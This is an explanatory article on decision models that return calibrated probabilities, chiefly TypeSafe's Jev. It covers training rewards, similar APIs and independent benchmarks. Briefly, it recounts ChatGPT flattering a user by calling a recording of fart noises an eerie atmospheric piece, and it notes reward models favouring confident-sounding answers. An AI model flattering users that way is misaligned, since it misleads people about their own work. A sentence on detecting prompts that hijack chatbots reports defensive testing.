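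Developers who know roughly what decisions their users face can choose other weights for testing or training. Tan and colleagues proved that if Kalai and colleagues' points are averaged across thresholds, using any non-negative weights that keep the average finite, a model can't raise its expected score by misstating its confidence or deliberately giving a wrong answer. But if nearly all the weight is close to a threshold of 75%, the model has almost no incentive to distinguish an 80% chance from a 99% one, and its confidence will be of little use to anyone with a stricter threshold.

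## Models trained to return decisions instead of text

A program can apply a threshold more consistently than a person can, but it needs a number to compare. Suppose a shop wants to refund a customer automatically whenever the parcel is at least 95% likely to have arrived broken. A chatbot's paragraph about the parcel is little use to the shop's software, which would have to work out a probability from the wording. A decision model receives a question with a fixed set of answers and returns a probability for each instead of text.

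TypeSafe's model Jev made the idea popular. Diogo Almeida, who co-wrote the InstructGPT paper, founded TypeSafe in 2024 with Erik Gafni and Sasha Sheng. He presents Jev as an answer to the limits of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method he helped develop.

### Almeida's argument

In *Jev CEO*, a conference talk from before Jev's launch, Almeida (2026) distinguishes assistance from automation. An assistant works with a person, so satisfying that person is part of the job. He counts coding agents such as Claude Code as assistance. Automation runs on a server with nobody watching, and it only has to do the task dependably. He thinks this difference explains why models can solve very hard mathematics problems while businesses still won't let them make expensive customer-service decisions.

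In his account, RLHF optimizes for human preference, RLVR for verifiable correctness, and TypeSafe's method for calibrated decisions. Calibration might matter because it can reduce the number of decisions people have to check. Suppose a model gets 950 of 1,000 refund requests right. If it is equally confident about all of them, someone has to check all 1,000 to find the errors. If the 50 errors are all among the 200 answers with the lowest confidence, the software can handle the other 800 alone.

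Almeida also thinks a problem with RLHF is that it teaches the policy to sound sure, because a reward model can easily detect and penalise expressions of doubt. His example is a social-media post in which someone sent ChatGPT a recording of fart noises and asked what it thought of their music. ChatGPT described the recording as an eerie atmospheric piece.

The experiments by Leng and colleagues support part of this, since their reward models gave higher scores to answers that stated high confidence. But InstructGPT's output contained made-up information about half as often as GPT-3's on tasks that required using only a source text, so RLHF doesn't always increase hallucination. InstructGPT's labellers also seem to have rewarded hedging, the opposite of what Almeida describes. He also estimates that practically all use of language models involves RLHF, so he has no comparable group of models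 without it to show that RLHF is what holds automation back.

Almeida's second and third targets are also more alike than they sound. He denies that TypeSafe's method is a form of RLVR, but he gives no formula for either. RLCR, which subtracts a Brier penalty from the correctness reward, uses the same automatic check as RLVR and still trains for calibration. The two targets differ in how the reward uses the result of that check.

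### What goes into Jev and what comes out

TypeSafe released Jev in early access on 15 September 2026, and Exame's *Ele ajudou a criar o ChatGPT* (2026) reports that it announced $40 million of seed funding at the same time. A developer sends Jev a state, which can be a message, a document or a record, along with one or more typed questions. AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026), a profile of the company, describes three main types:

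- **Choice** selects from named options.
- **Score** rates the state against a rubric.
- **Noul** estimates the probability that a statement is true.

A later version added Box, which returns the coordinates of a rectangle around something in an image and which TypeSafe recommends only for prototypes.

*GLiDE* (2026), a paper about a different decision model, gives an example in which the state is an order whose parcel arrived damaged, with two photos attached, and the question is what the agent should do next. The desired output is 0.64 for a refund, 0.21 for a replacement, 0.11 for escalating the case and 0.04 for asking for more information. Ordinary code then handles the next steps. In TypeSafe's example, Jev estimates whether a customer is asking for a refund, while the application checks whether the customer is eligible and applies the refund limit.

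Jev evaluates all the questions in a request in parallel and independently, so adding a question shouldn't change the other answers. The answers can therefore be inconsistent. For example, Jev could assign a 90% probability to a customer wanting a refund and still route the message to technical support. With Choice and Score, it also returns a confidence value, which summarises how concentrated the probabilities are.

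According to Exame, TypeSafe claims that Jev answers in 70 to 500 milliseconds and avoids hallucinations because it doesn't generate free text. The second claim is true only in the sense that Jev can't return a department that isn't on the list. It can still give the wrong department a probability of 97%.

One customer, the recruitment service Jack & Jill, uses Jev to score 6,000 candidates for each job and passes the top 2,000 to another model. TypeSafe reports that switching from a small Gemini model cut the cost of scoring 1,000 candidates from about 76 cents to 9 cents. In an offline test, both models' shortlists included about 94% of the candidates whom hiring managers later asked to meet. This is good evidence about cost, but it doesn't show whether Jev's probabilities are calibrated, because a shortlist depends only on the order of the scores.

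### What is unknown about RLCD

TypeSafe calls its training method reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions (RLCD). The stated goal is calibration, but the company has not published the algorithm, the training data or the role of human labels. *Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith and colleagues, 2026) notes that Jev's architecture is also unpublished.

Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, cites TypeSafe for the claim that RLCD optimises probabilities against outcomes instead of human preferences. But for many of the questions people put to Jev, the only available outcome is somebody's judgment. For example, no program can check whether a rambling email amounts to a request for a refund. If people supplied the labels for such questions, Jev's probability is a forecast of what a labeller would say, much like a reward model's probability that a labeller would prefer one reply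 to another.

Other researchers had already used the name RLCD in 2023 for reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation, which creates preference pairs by prompting a model in two opposite ways and is unrelated to calibrated decisions.

Several open projects have tried to build something similar. *Typed Decision Models* (2026) lists a small Qwen model as a third-party replication of RLCD. Because the original is secret, such a project can reproduce its interface and stated goal, but nobody outside TypeSafe can tell whether it reproduces the method.

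### The reward in eve-rlcd

The clearest public example is eve-rlcd, a small open model by Anthony Maio, whose reward Antunes and colleagues describe. The model gives each option *a* a probability p_a, and the program draws one option at random according to those probabilities. The reward is

r_a = c_a − p_a

where c_a is 1 if the drawn option is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer that the model thought unlikely earns a lot, and a wrong answer that it thought likely costs a lot.

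This simple rule turns out to train the model on the Brier score. REINFORCE multiplies the reward by ∇ log p_a, the direction that makes the drawn option more likely. Averaged over the draws, the step is

sum over a of p_a × (c_a − p_a) × ∇ log p_a

Since p_a × ∇ log p_a equals ∇p_a, this simplifies to

sum over a of (c_a − p_a) × ∇p_a

The Brier score for a question with several options is the sum of (p_a − c_a)² over the options, and its gradient is the sum of 2(p_a − c_a) × ∇p_a. The average step is therefore half the negative gradient, so on average the model's parameters move in the direction that lowers the score fastest.

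Suppose there are three possible responses to the damaged parcel, and the model assigns a probability of 0.5 to a refund, 0.3 to a replacement and 0.2 to escalation. The right answer is a replacement. Each response has a score, and its probability is proportional to e raised to that score. The table shows how sampling each response would change the three scores, before multiplying by the learning rate.

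| Option drawn | Chance | Reward | Refund score | Replacement score | Escalation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.25 | +0.15 | +0.10 |
| Replacement | 0.3 | +0.7 | −0.35 | +0.49 | −0.14 |
| Escalation | 0.2 | −0.2 | +0.10 | +0.06 | −0.16 |
| Average, weighted by chance | | −0.08 | −0.210 | +0.234 | −0.024 |

The Brier score here is 0.5² + 0.7² + 0.2² = 0.78. Its gradient with respect to the three scores is (0.420, −0.468, 0.048). Halving these values and reversing their signs gives the bottom row.

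Subtracting p_a changes what the model learns, unlike subtracting an ordinary baseline to reduce noise, because p_a depends on which option the program drew. Suppose that in cases like this a refund is right 70% of the time, a replacement 20% and escalation 10%. With a plain reward of 1 or 0, the model gets the highest average reward by putting all its probability on a refund. With eve-rlcd's reward, the average step is zero when the model assigns these options probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

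The program has to treat the subtracted probability as a fixed number, as REINFORCE normally does with a reward. If it also adjusted the model to make that subtraction smaller, it would maximise the average reward, and the probabilities that do so are halfway between the true ones and an even split, at about 0.52, 0.27 and 0.22.

### Laya's noisy scores

The training program for Laya, an open decision model from Convai Innovations, adds normally distributed noise to the options' scores instead of drawing an option at random. It then rewards the resulting probabilities with a proper scoring rule. If the noise improves the reward, the update moves the scores in the direction of the noise.

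In the parcel example, suppose the noise raises the score for a replacement by 0.4 and lowers the score for a refund by 0.2. The probability of a replacement rises from 0.30 to 0.42, while that of a refund falls from 0.50 to 0.39 and that of the third option from 0.20 to 0.19. The reward is the logarithm of the replacement's probability, so it rises from −1.20 to −0.86, and training reinforces the change.

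On average, this follows the gradient of the noise-smoothed scoring rule, as Antunes and colleagues point out. The smoothing slightly shifts the optimum. With the logarithmic score, training makes the average of the noisy probabilities match the truth. Noise tends to pull that average towards an even split, so the model learns to offset this with scores that are a little too extreme once the noise is removed. The effect is small if the noise is small. Laya's developers also calibrate the finished model separately for each question type and number of options.

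*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) reports, based on Laya's code, that Laya's reward combines the logarithmic score with two other strictly proper rules, and that training also uses cross-entropy. Cross-entropy applies the logarithmic penalty without noise or sampling, so part of Laya's training isn't reinforcement learning.

### The case for training on the score directly

Antunes and colleagues argue that there is no reason to sample when the label is known. If the correct decision was a replacement, a program can compute the bottom row of the table exactly and apply it every time. Sampling reaches the same optimum, but with noisier steps. In the third row, for instance, the program samples escalation and raises the score for a refund, though both are wrong.

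They see a use for reinforcement learning when the developer learns only the outcome of the chosen action. For example, an office that sends a court letter to the wrong department finds out that this department was wrong, but not which one was right. Eve-rlcd's reward can still be computed in such cases because it needs only the result for the option drawn, whereas the Brier score requires knowing the right option. Maio makes the same point about eve-rlcd. This argument doesn't justify Laya's reward, which scores a full set of probabilities in a way that also requires knowing the right option.

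Even then, the sampling has to happen in real use, so an office would sometimes have to send letters to departments to which the model gives a low probability. If the office always followed the model's first choice, it would learn nothing about the alternatives.

The argument depends on the model returning its probabilities in a single step. RLCR and the forecasting models write out their reasoning first, and a program can't differentiate through a choice of words as it can through a probability, so they have a reason to use reinforcement learning even though their labels are known. The argument is also purely mathematical, as Antunes and colleagues didn't train the same model both ways to measure the effect of the sampling noise.

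Their own model takes the direct approach. They work at Softplan, a Brazilian software company, and their main example is routing court communications to the right legal unit. The model is an encoder, a network that reads text but doesn't generate any, with about 110 million trained parameters in its main body. For choices and yes-or-no questions, the loss is the sum of the logarithmic and Brier scores. For ordered scales, the ranked probability score replaces the Brier score, because it penalises distant mistakes more heavily. If the right level is "high", the Brier score gives the same penalty to a model that splits its probability evenly between "medium" and "high" as to one that splits it evenly between "low" and "high". The ranked probability score gives the first a penalty of 0.25 and the second 0.50.

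Code can also combine the model's probabilities without first rounding each one to "yes" or "no". Suppose a letter is urgent if it mentions either a court injunction or a fine, and the model gives each a probability of 40%. Code that rounds each answer to "no" first concludes that the letter isn't urgent. But if the two are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.6 × 0.6, or 64%.

Training with a proper scoring rule evidently doesn't guarantee calibration on new questions. In early results on new synthetic choice questions, the model's average confidence was 86.5%, but its accuracy was only 67.8%. Temperature scaling cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.188 to 0.033, but the same temperature made the probabilities worse on public datasets.

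In a first test on real legal documents, the model agreed with Softplan's existing language-model classifier on 91.2% of cases, compared with 90.2% for a simple word-frequency model. It did much better than the word-frequency model on rare document types. Because the labels came from the existing classifier, the test measures how well the model imitates that classifier, including any of its mistakes.

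### Reading decisions from an ordinary language model

A developer may be able to get decisions from an ordinary language model instead of a special one. *LLM-as-Jev* (Li and Wagle, 2026) takes the decision from the probabilities that an ordinary model gives to the tokens naming the options.

The prompt contains the state and a numbered list of options, and ends with "Best answer: [". The model would naturally continue with a number and a closing bracket. To score option 12, the program multiplies the probabilities of "1", of "2" after that, and of "]" after both. The bracket distinguishes option 1 from option 12, which also starts with "1". The list fixes all the possible continuations in advance, so the program can score them together without generating any text.

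Some probability always goes to other text, so the program rescales the results:

P(option k) = L_k / (L_1 + L_2 + … + L_K)

where L_k is the product for option k. If three options have products of 0.45, 0.27 and 0.18, they add up to 0.90, and dividing by that gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Simpler versions use letters and read only one token, but they run out of letters at 26 options. Li and Wagle tested theirs on a task with 77.

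Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, answered 188 of 231 questions correctly this way on JevBench, a public benchmark for decision models. It was equally accurate when it wrote its answers out. Fine-tuning all its parameters gave three fewer correct answers, and a lighter form of fine-tuning gave six more, so neither shows a clear effect. Training mattered much more for a model with 0.6 billion parameters. Full fine-tuning raised its accuracy on JevBench by about one percentage point but cut its ECE from 0.28 to 0.12. It also raised the model's accuracy on the 77-option task from 22% to 60%.

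This is some evidence that the larger model, at least, doesn't need a new kind of training to make good decisions. But it doesn't refute Almeida, because Qwen3.5-4B is far from dependable enough to run unattended.

The fine-tuning again uses a scoring rule directly, this time the logarithmic scoring rule. The rule compares only the permitted labels, so by itself it would let the model change in every other respect. To prevent this, Li and Wagle add KL penalties, like the one in RLHF, that keep the total probability of the labels, the relative probabilities of other tokens and the model's ordinary text close to the original.

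Letting the model reason before it decides raised accuracy on JevBench from 81.4% to 94.8%. However, Yaldiz and colleagues found that after a model writes out its reasoning, its final token tends to copy the conclusion with near certainty. Reasoning may therefore make the probabilities less useful, and it certainly takes more time. *GLiDE* tries to avoid the delay by training a fast model to imitate the answers of models that reason.

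Demir trained Qwen3-8B to match Jev's probabilities on 10,000 legal questions, without using the correct answers, and it became well calibrated. A developer with access to a good decision model can therefore transfer some of its calibration to another model without knowing how the original was trained.

One weakness of reading probabilities from labels is that the labels carry meaning, which a written answer can hide. *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* (2026) tested a small model trained with uppercase letters, changing only the option codes at test time. Its accuracy on a reading test fell from 76% with uppercase letters to 67% with lowercase ones and 59% with symbols. The order of the options can also matter. *AnyJev Technical Report* (2026) describes a partial remedy, in which the program asks the question several times, rotating the options each time, and averages the probabilities. Antunes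 and colleagues instead built their encoder so that the options occupy the same position and can't influence one another as the network reads them. Reordering the list then can't change the answer, except through tiny rounding errors.

### OpenAI's Decisions API

OpenAI, where Almeida worked on InstructGPT, now sells a similar service. It previewed the Decisions API on 29 September 2026, opened a public beta on 6 October and made it generally available on 22 October, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、判断処理に特化した「Decisions API」を一般提供 GPT-6 Lunaを基盤に高速化* (2026). The API runs on GPT-6 Luna, one of OpenAI's general models, and OpenAI claims it is up to ten times as fast as the same model used through the ordinary interface. Developers pay $0.10 per million input tokens and nothing for output, and can put up to 400 questions in one request.

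The three question types closely match Jev's. A predicate returns the probability that a condition is true, such as 0.92 for visible damage in a product photo. A choice selects from options the developer describes, and OpenAI advises including a fallback such as "other". Without one, the model has to divide all its probability among the listed options even when none of them fits.

In an example from *OpenAI lancia Decisions API* (2026), a customer complains about being charged twice, and the model assigns a probability of 0.95 to the billing department, with a confidence of 0.93. The developer sets the threshold above which the software routes the message without asking a person. These descriptions cover only the interface, so it is unclear whether OpenAI trained GPT-6 Luna specifically for calibrated decisions or reads the probabilities from the model much as Li and Wagle do.

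The third type, a score, places the input on an ordered scale. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI Decisions API* explains that the score is the average of the levels, weighted by their probabilities, so it can fall between two levels. If a fault has a 20% chance of being level 1, 50% of being level 2 and 30% of being level 3, its score is 2.1. Different probabilities can give the same score. A fault that is certainly level 2 scores 2, and so does one that is equally likely to be trivial (level 1) or serious (level 3). Software that should call an engineer for every serious fault therefore needs the probability of level 3, not just the score.

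## Independent tests of decision models

TypeSafe says Jev's probabilities are calibrated, but it has published no results on public benchmarks. According to *Typed Decision Models*, the company instead compares Jev's answers in sample workflows with the average answer of two frontier models. Jev could match those models and still be wrong, so independent tests are better evidence.

### Accuracy and calibration on public datasets

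In *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) ran Jev 1.13 on 37 public datasets. The group, based mainly at the University of Bonn, sent 346,009 requests, which cost $9.15. They wrote one question template per dataset, tried it on 20 examples from outside the test data, then froze it. They sent the same requests to two ordinary open models, Qwen3.8-27B and the much smaller Gemma-4-E4B, and read the probability of each option's token without letting the models write anything.

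Each cell gives accuracy and then the expected calibration error (ECE), both in percent:

| Dataset | Jev | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, film reviews | 96.5, 1.9 | 96.5, 1.8 | 95.6, 3.9 |
| MMLU, exam questions | 91.8, 2.5 | 81.7, 4.5 | 67.4, 24.1 |
| WinoGrande, common sense | 91.4, 2.5 | 76.3, 4.3 | 61.6, 29.0 |
| CLINC150, requests to an assistant | 89.5, 2.5 | 88.8, 3.7 | 68.3, 24.3 |
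| Banking77, customer queries | 79.7, 8.7 | 77.4, 9.4 | 67.0, 26.7 |
| ANLI, whether a statement follows from a text | 73.9, 10.2 | 74.0, 9.2 | 53.9, 41.7 |
| Emotion, social media posts | 58.5, 27.9 | 57.1, 24.9 | 56.9, 40.1 |

Jev scored higher than Qwen on 27 datasets, lower on nine and the same on one. The 95% intervals did not overlap on 11 of the 27 datasets where Jev led, but they overlapped on all nine where Qwen led. Gemma scored lower than Jev on all 37 datasets.

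The calibration claim holds up well for questions with a list of options. Over 279,925 such answers, Jev's expected calibration error was 2.8%, compared with 6.3% for Qwen and 20.8% for Gemma. But three large datasets supplied 63% of those answers. When Deußer and colleagues weighted each dataset equally and included yes-or-no questions, Jev averaged 7.4% and Qwen 7.5%, so Qwen, an ordinary open model, was about as well calibrated as Jev on a typical dataset.

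Jev's ECE tended to be highest on the datasets where it was least accurate. Its worst result was on Emotion, whose labels come from hashtags. Wrong labels are probably not the main reason for the apparent overconfidence, though they could explain some of it. *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (Rafe and Das, 2026) also tested Jev on naming the emotion in 492 Reddit comments whose human raters had agreed, and Jev's ECE was still 20%.

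Jev's confidence is still useful for sorting its answers. Among the half of its answers where Jev was most confident, 96.3% were right on Banking77 and 86.9% on ANLI. This supports Almeida's case for automating the confident decisions and having people check the rest. Qwen's most confident half did nearly as well on Banking77 (94.5%) and slightly better on ANLI (88.0%), so the approach doesn't depend on Jev.

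### Decisions in sequence

Software agents make many decisions in a row, and each one changes the situation for the next. Deußer and colleagues tested this with five text-based games, in which the model picked one of the legal actions at every step. The table shows the percentage of games completed, except for Blackjack, where it shows how often the model chose the best action:

| Task | Jev | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-E4B | Reference player |
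|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, household chores | 35.1 | 54.5 | 6.7 | 90.3 |
| TextWorld, searching and cooking | 42.2 | 51.1 | 12.2 | 100 |
| BabyAI-Text, moving around a grid | 20.8 | 16.8 | 4.8 | 100 |
| FrozenLake, crossing slippery ice | 13.4 | 9.4 | 4.2 | 74.8 |
| Blackjack | 90.0 | 84.9 | 78.1 | 100 |

Qwen's lead on ALFWorld is clear, but its lead on TextWorld could be due to chance. Jev got stuck in 21 of the 134 ALFWorld games, taking the same action with the same result at least ten times in a row, although every request listed its earlier steps. Its average confidence there was 43%, but it chose the expert's action only 18% of the time. Some of that gap comes from the expert's fixed search order, since other orders can also work.

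In FrozenLake, the player can slip sideways into a hole, so the safest route often follows a wall and leads away from the goal. Jev moved away from the goal in only two of 4,354 decisions, although doing so would have been best about half the time. The problem largely disappeared when the description of each option included where the move could end. Jev can apparently choose between stated consequences much better than it can work them out, so developers should use ordinary code to track past steps and list each action's possible results.

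### Thresholds for yes-or-no questions

A 50% threshold often works badly for deciding when to act on Jev's yes-or-no probabilities. On eight datasets with one yes-or-no question per request, the probabilities were slightly too low. In a small test on detecting prompts that try to hijack a chatbot, Jev flagged only half of the attacks, though it nearly always gave an attack a higher probability than a harmless prompt.

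When a request asked about many labels at once, most of them rare, Jev instead overestimated how often they applied. It gave "yes" an average probability of 21%, but only 4% of the labels applied. Jev answers each question separately, so the request gives it no indication that a comment rarely expresses more than one or two of the 28 emotions.

Deußer and colleagues then chose a separate threshold for each label using 1,000 labelled examples. On UNFAIR-ToS, where the task is to spot eight kinds of unfair clause in terms of service, this raised Jev's F1 score from 0.50 to 0.75 and Qwen's from 0.58 to 0.76. F1 is high only if a model finds most of the unfair clauses and raises few false alarms. On a German dataset of void contract clauses, tuning the thresholds didn't help Jev, because its probabilities did not separate void clauses from valid ones well enough.

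### Classifiers trained for one task

A developer with 1,000 labelled examples could also use them to train a conventional classifier. Rafe and Das, at Texas State University, made this comparison. They tested Jev, seven open decision models, four ordinary language models and several classifiers on the same items. The strongest classifier was DeBERTa-v3-large, an encoder with fewer than half a billion parameters, which they fine-tuned separately for each task. Accuracy is in percent:

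| Task | Fine-tuned DeBERTa | Jev | Kev-9B (open imitation) | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business workflows | 79.3 | 73.2 | 71.2 | 74.1 |
| CLINC-150, 150 kinds of request | 95.3 | 91.3 | 85.0 | 94.2 |
| Banking77 | 95.0 | 82.1 | 84.9 | 82.1 |
| Emotion, labels people agreed on | 75.6 | 60.4 | 60.8 | 57.3 |
| Emotion, labels from hashtags | 93.8 | 50.4 | 52.8 | 47.4 |
| Politeness | 72.9 | 65.7 | 47.6 | 66.1 |
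| Whether a discussion will turn hostile | 59.2 | 55.8 | 53.0 | 58.8 |
| Who holds power in a discussion | 58.6 | 60.8 | 59.4 | 61.4 |

The classifier came first on every task but the last, and its lead over Jev was statistically significant on all except the last two. Part of the advantage comes from learning the habits of whoever made the labels. The workflow labels, for instance, come from a small language model, so "accuracy" there means agreement with that model. Learning the labelers' habits doesn't explain the 15-point lead on emotions that human raters agreed on.

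A broader study had similar results. *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (2026) replaced the methods in 24 published language-processing papers with Jev, using 46 test sets. With a margin of half a point, it counted Jev as an adequate replacement on 12. These were all eight test sets where the original method had not trained on the paper's labels, but only four of the 38 where it had. Decision models from Cloudflare, OpenAI and Microsoft had the same outcome as Jev on most test sets, so this limit isn't specific to TypeSafe.

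Jev's main advantage is that it needs no labelled data and is cheap. In Rafe and Das's tests, 1,000 workflow decisions cost $0.0079 with Jev, $0.022 with Gemma-4-31B when they read its option probabilities directly, and $0.062 when Gemma wrote its probabilities out. Jev typically answered in 138 milliseconds. One small open imitation cost $0.002, but that figure assumes a rented processor that is never idle. If the processor were busy a quarter of the time, the imitation would cost about as much as Jev.

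### How many decisions could run unattended

For automation, the practical measure is the share of decisions that software can make alone while keeping errors below a limit. Rafe and Das set the limit at 5% and chose each model's confidence threshold on separate data. On CLINC-150, Jev could handle 93% of requests, and 4.9% of those decisions were wrong. On the workflows, it could handle only 17%, and 5.8% of those were wrong.

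Those thresholds aimed for a 5% error rate but did not guarantee it. Under a stricter method, which keeps the error rate within 5% with at least 90% confidence, Jev could handle 53% of the CLINC-150 requests and 8% of the workflow decisions. The workflow figures may be too low because the labels are unreliable. Still, Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary model whose decisions were read from the probabilities it gave each option, could handle 16% of the workflow decisions under the same method, twice as many as Jev.

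Sending only the doubtful cases to a stronger model saves money, even when it is no more accurate than using the stronger model for every case. When Jev passed its least confident 26% of CLINC-150 requests to Gemma-4-31B, the pair matched Gemma's accuracy of 94.2% at 64% of Gemma's cost.

Real requests may also fit none of the options. With a threshold that kept errors on valid requests near 5%, Jev accepted 31% of the requests that matched none of the 150 categories. Adding an "out of scope" option and choosing the threshold again cut this to 19.5%, while Jev still routed 92.5% of the valid requests. With the same option, Qwen3.6-27B accepted 3.5% of the requests that matched no category. A low calibration error on valid requests therefore doesn't ensure that a model will reject requests that fit none of the options.

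Sharma, Duncan and colleagues (2026), in *TypedBench*, tested more directly how models handle uncertainty. They generated support tickets whose priority follows from a written rule, then deleted a fact that the rule needs, so that two priority levels fitted equally well. A model should therefore give each level a probability of 50%. Jev gave its top level 89% on average, while the open Kev models gave theirs between 28% and 51%.

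### Rewording the question

In *TypedBench*, a program generates new tickets and a rule determines the right answers, so a model can't have memorised the answers. *TypedBench* also restates the priority rule in several fair ways without changing its meaning. Jev applied the rule more accurately than the open models, but its accuracy varied by 24 percentage points between wordings. The Kev models' accuracy varied by 12 to 18 points. The two versions of Laya varied by 15 and 7 points, although they barely did better than always choosing the most common priority level.

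*TypedBench* also accounts for chance when it measures calibration. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 100 statements a probability of 50%, the share that turn out true will typically differ from 50% by about 4 points, so some calibration error is unavoidable in a small test. Almost every model's calibration error was above this noise level on almost every question, and it was often several times as large.

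Jev was under-confident on every question in the main *TypedBench* test, whereas Deußer and colleagues found it overconfident on 20 of 22 multiple-choice datasets. Applying the same correction to all tasks would therefore worsen its calibration on some of them. Under-confidence can also lead to bad decisions when one kind of mistake is worse than another. If the true chance of frost is 5% and the forecast is 15%, the fruit grower with a 10% threshold covers the trees unnecessarily. In *TypedBench*, weighing Jev's probabilities against the harm from each kind of mistake sometimes led to worse decisions than taking its top answer.

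The names of the options can matter even more than the wording of the rule. Each option in a request has a short name and a description. Rafe and Das swapped the names in yes-or-no questions, so that "yes" was attached to the description of the negative answer and "no" to the positive one. A model that followed the descriptions would keep choosing the same description. Jev switched descriptions on 50.5% of the workflow questions, compared with 1.3% when Rafe and Das repeated a request unchanged. It switched on 97.2% of the questions about whether a discussion would turn hostile.

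Few developers would label options backwards on purpose, so these rates exaggerate the practical danger. But a carelessly chosen name could bias an answer in the same way, which developers can easily avoid by using digits or random letters as names. With those, at most 2.8% of Jev's answers differed from the ones it gave with the normal names.

Among the open imitations, Laya changed 91 of every 100 answers on the workflow questions, while the four larger imitations built on Qwen models changed only 4 to 7. Two of the ordinary language models changed 40 to 49. Jev, Laya and some ordinary language models therefore share the weakness of reading names instead of descriptions, but the larger imitations show that a decision model can largely avoid it.

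### Probabilities that should add up

If the chance that a label applies is 70%, the chance that it doesn't must be 30%. Calibration tests rarely check this, because they usually include only one form of each question. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) used 160 items, each with three labels of which exactly one applies. In one set, the labels are that a statement follows from a text, contradicts it, or does neither. For each label, the researchers asked Jev whether it applied and, in a separate request, whether it did not.

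The sum of Jev's two probabilities differed from 100% by 6.4 points on average, of which random variation between identical requests would explain only about 1.3 points. Qwen3.8-27B was off by 29.3 points when the researchers read its token probabilities and by 12.2 when it wrote out its probabilities, so Jev was more consistent than Qwen by either method. Jev's misses were mostly on uncertain cases, and it was off by only 1.8 points where it was nearly sure.

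Small errors in separately estimated probabilities add up as the number of options grows. Jev's separate probabilities for the three labels totalled 114% on average, so software that treated them as shares of 100% would overstate at least one of them. A single question that lists all three options avoids this, because its probabilities always total 100%. But *Typed Decision Models* cites one set of tasks where asking about each option separately and rescaling the answers gave much better calibration.

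According to Li and colleagues, TypeSafe tells developers in its guidance that answers to separate questions need not be consistent with each other, and warns them not to reuse a threshold from one question type for another. The measurements support that warning, since Jev's yes-or-no and multiple-choice probabilities for the same label differed by 9 points on average.

### Reordering the options

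Average accuracy can also hide changes in individual answers. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (Song, Zheng et al., 2026) tested Jev 1.13, the newer Jev 1.14, twelve open imitations and six language models on 1,700 difficult academic and legal questions, giving each model every question with the options in eight different orders.

Jev's accuracy stayed near 50% and varied by less than two points. But reversing the options for version 1.14 made 113 right answers wrong and 120 wrong answers right, so the total rose by only seven. Over all eight orders, Jev 1.13 got 27.0% of its initially correct answers wrong at least once, and Jev 1.14 got 27.8% wrong, so the update evidently did not fix the problem.

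Some of these losses are unrelated to order, because Jev can change its answer to a repeated request. Over eight identical requests, it lost about 9% of its initially right answers, roughly a third of its loss under reordering. Among the language models, GPT-6.1-sol lost about 11% under reordering and GLM-5.3-Flash lost 48%, though most of GLM's instability also appeared when the order stayed fixed.

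The open imitations almost never changed an answer when the order was fixed, but they lost between 23% and 64% of their right answers when the order changed. A developer who tested such a model only by repeating identical requests would think it was stable. Asking in several orders and taking the majority answer helped Jev only modestly, because many of its answers were wrong in every order. These questions are much harder than most routing decisions, and Jev was less sensitive to order on easier questions. Among ten-option questions, it lost 16–20% of its right answers on easy ones and at least half on hard ones.

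### Contamination and the role of RLCD

Some of Jev's benchmark scores may overstate its ability. TypeSafe lists arithmetic among Jev's weaknesses, and Jev doesn't write out its working. Yet Deußer and colleagues found that it correctly answered 94.3% of MMLU's calculation-heavy questions and 91.3% of the others. Both open models did worse on the calculation-heavy questions, with Qwen scoring 74.7% on them and 83.0% on the rest. But on C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, Jev also did worse on calculations than on other questions.

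One explanation is that the test questions were in Jev's training data (contamination). Deußer and colleagues moved every answer to a different letter, and accuracy stayed at 94.3%, so Jev had not just memorised letters. When they hid the question and showed only the options, accuracy fell to 31.5%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Neither check rules out that Jev had memorised questions together with their answers. Changing the numbers in the problems would be a better test, but the researchers left that to later work. They consider exposure to the questions the most plausible explanation.

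Such exposure can make a model's scores misleading, as the open model decider-2b shows. In Rafe and Das's tests, it scored 80% on the hashtag-labelled emotion task, 30 points more than Jev, but its published training data include other posts from the same collection. On the Reddit comments, which it had not trained on, its lead shrank to an insignificant 1.4 points. Nobody outside TypeSafe can check Jev's training data this way.

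The same secrecy makes it impossible to tell how much RLCD, TypeSafe's training method, contributes to Jev's results. They may come from RLCD, a strong underlying model, good data or a later correction of Jev's probabilities. Comparisons with other models can't separate these causes, but they show that good calibration is possible without RLCD. On the workflow decisions, Jev's ECE was 3.3% as delivered. After Rafe and Das fitted temperatures on separate data, the four larger open imitations had ECEs between 2.6% and 4.7%, and Qwen3.6-27B, which has no special decision training, had an ECE of 2.9%.

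Ordinary supervised training can also produce large gains in accuracy. Kev-9B was trained with cross-entropy and beat its untrained base model by 15 points on the workflows and 12 on CLINC-150. Laya, which was trained using reinforcement learning with proper scoring rules, scored only 37% on the workflows, below the 47% it would have scored by ignoring the input and guessing the most common answers. This is only weak evidence against the method, because Laya is a much smaller model.

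Jev does need less adjustment on some tasks. Kev-9B comes with a fixed temperature that its developer chose using questions with few options. On CLINC-150, which has 150 options, this temperature raised Kev-9B's ECE from 5% to 38%, while Jev's ECE was 3%. Testing whether RLCD explains the difference would require training the same model on the same data twice, once with RLCD and once directly on a scoring rule. At present only TypeSafe could run that experiment.
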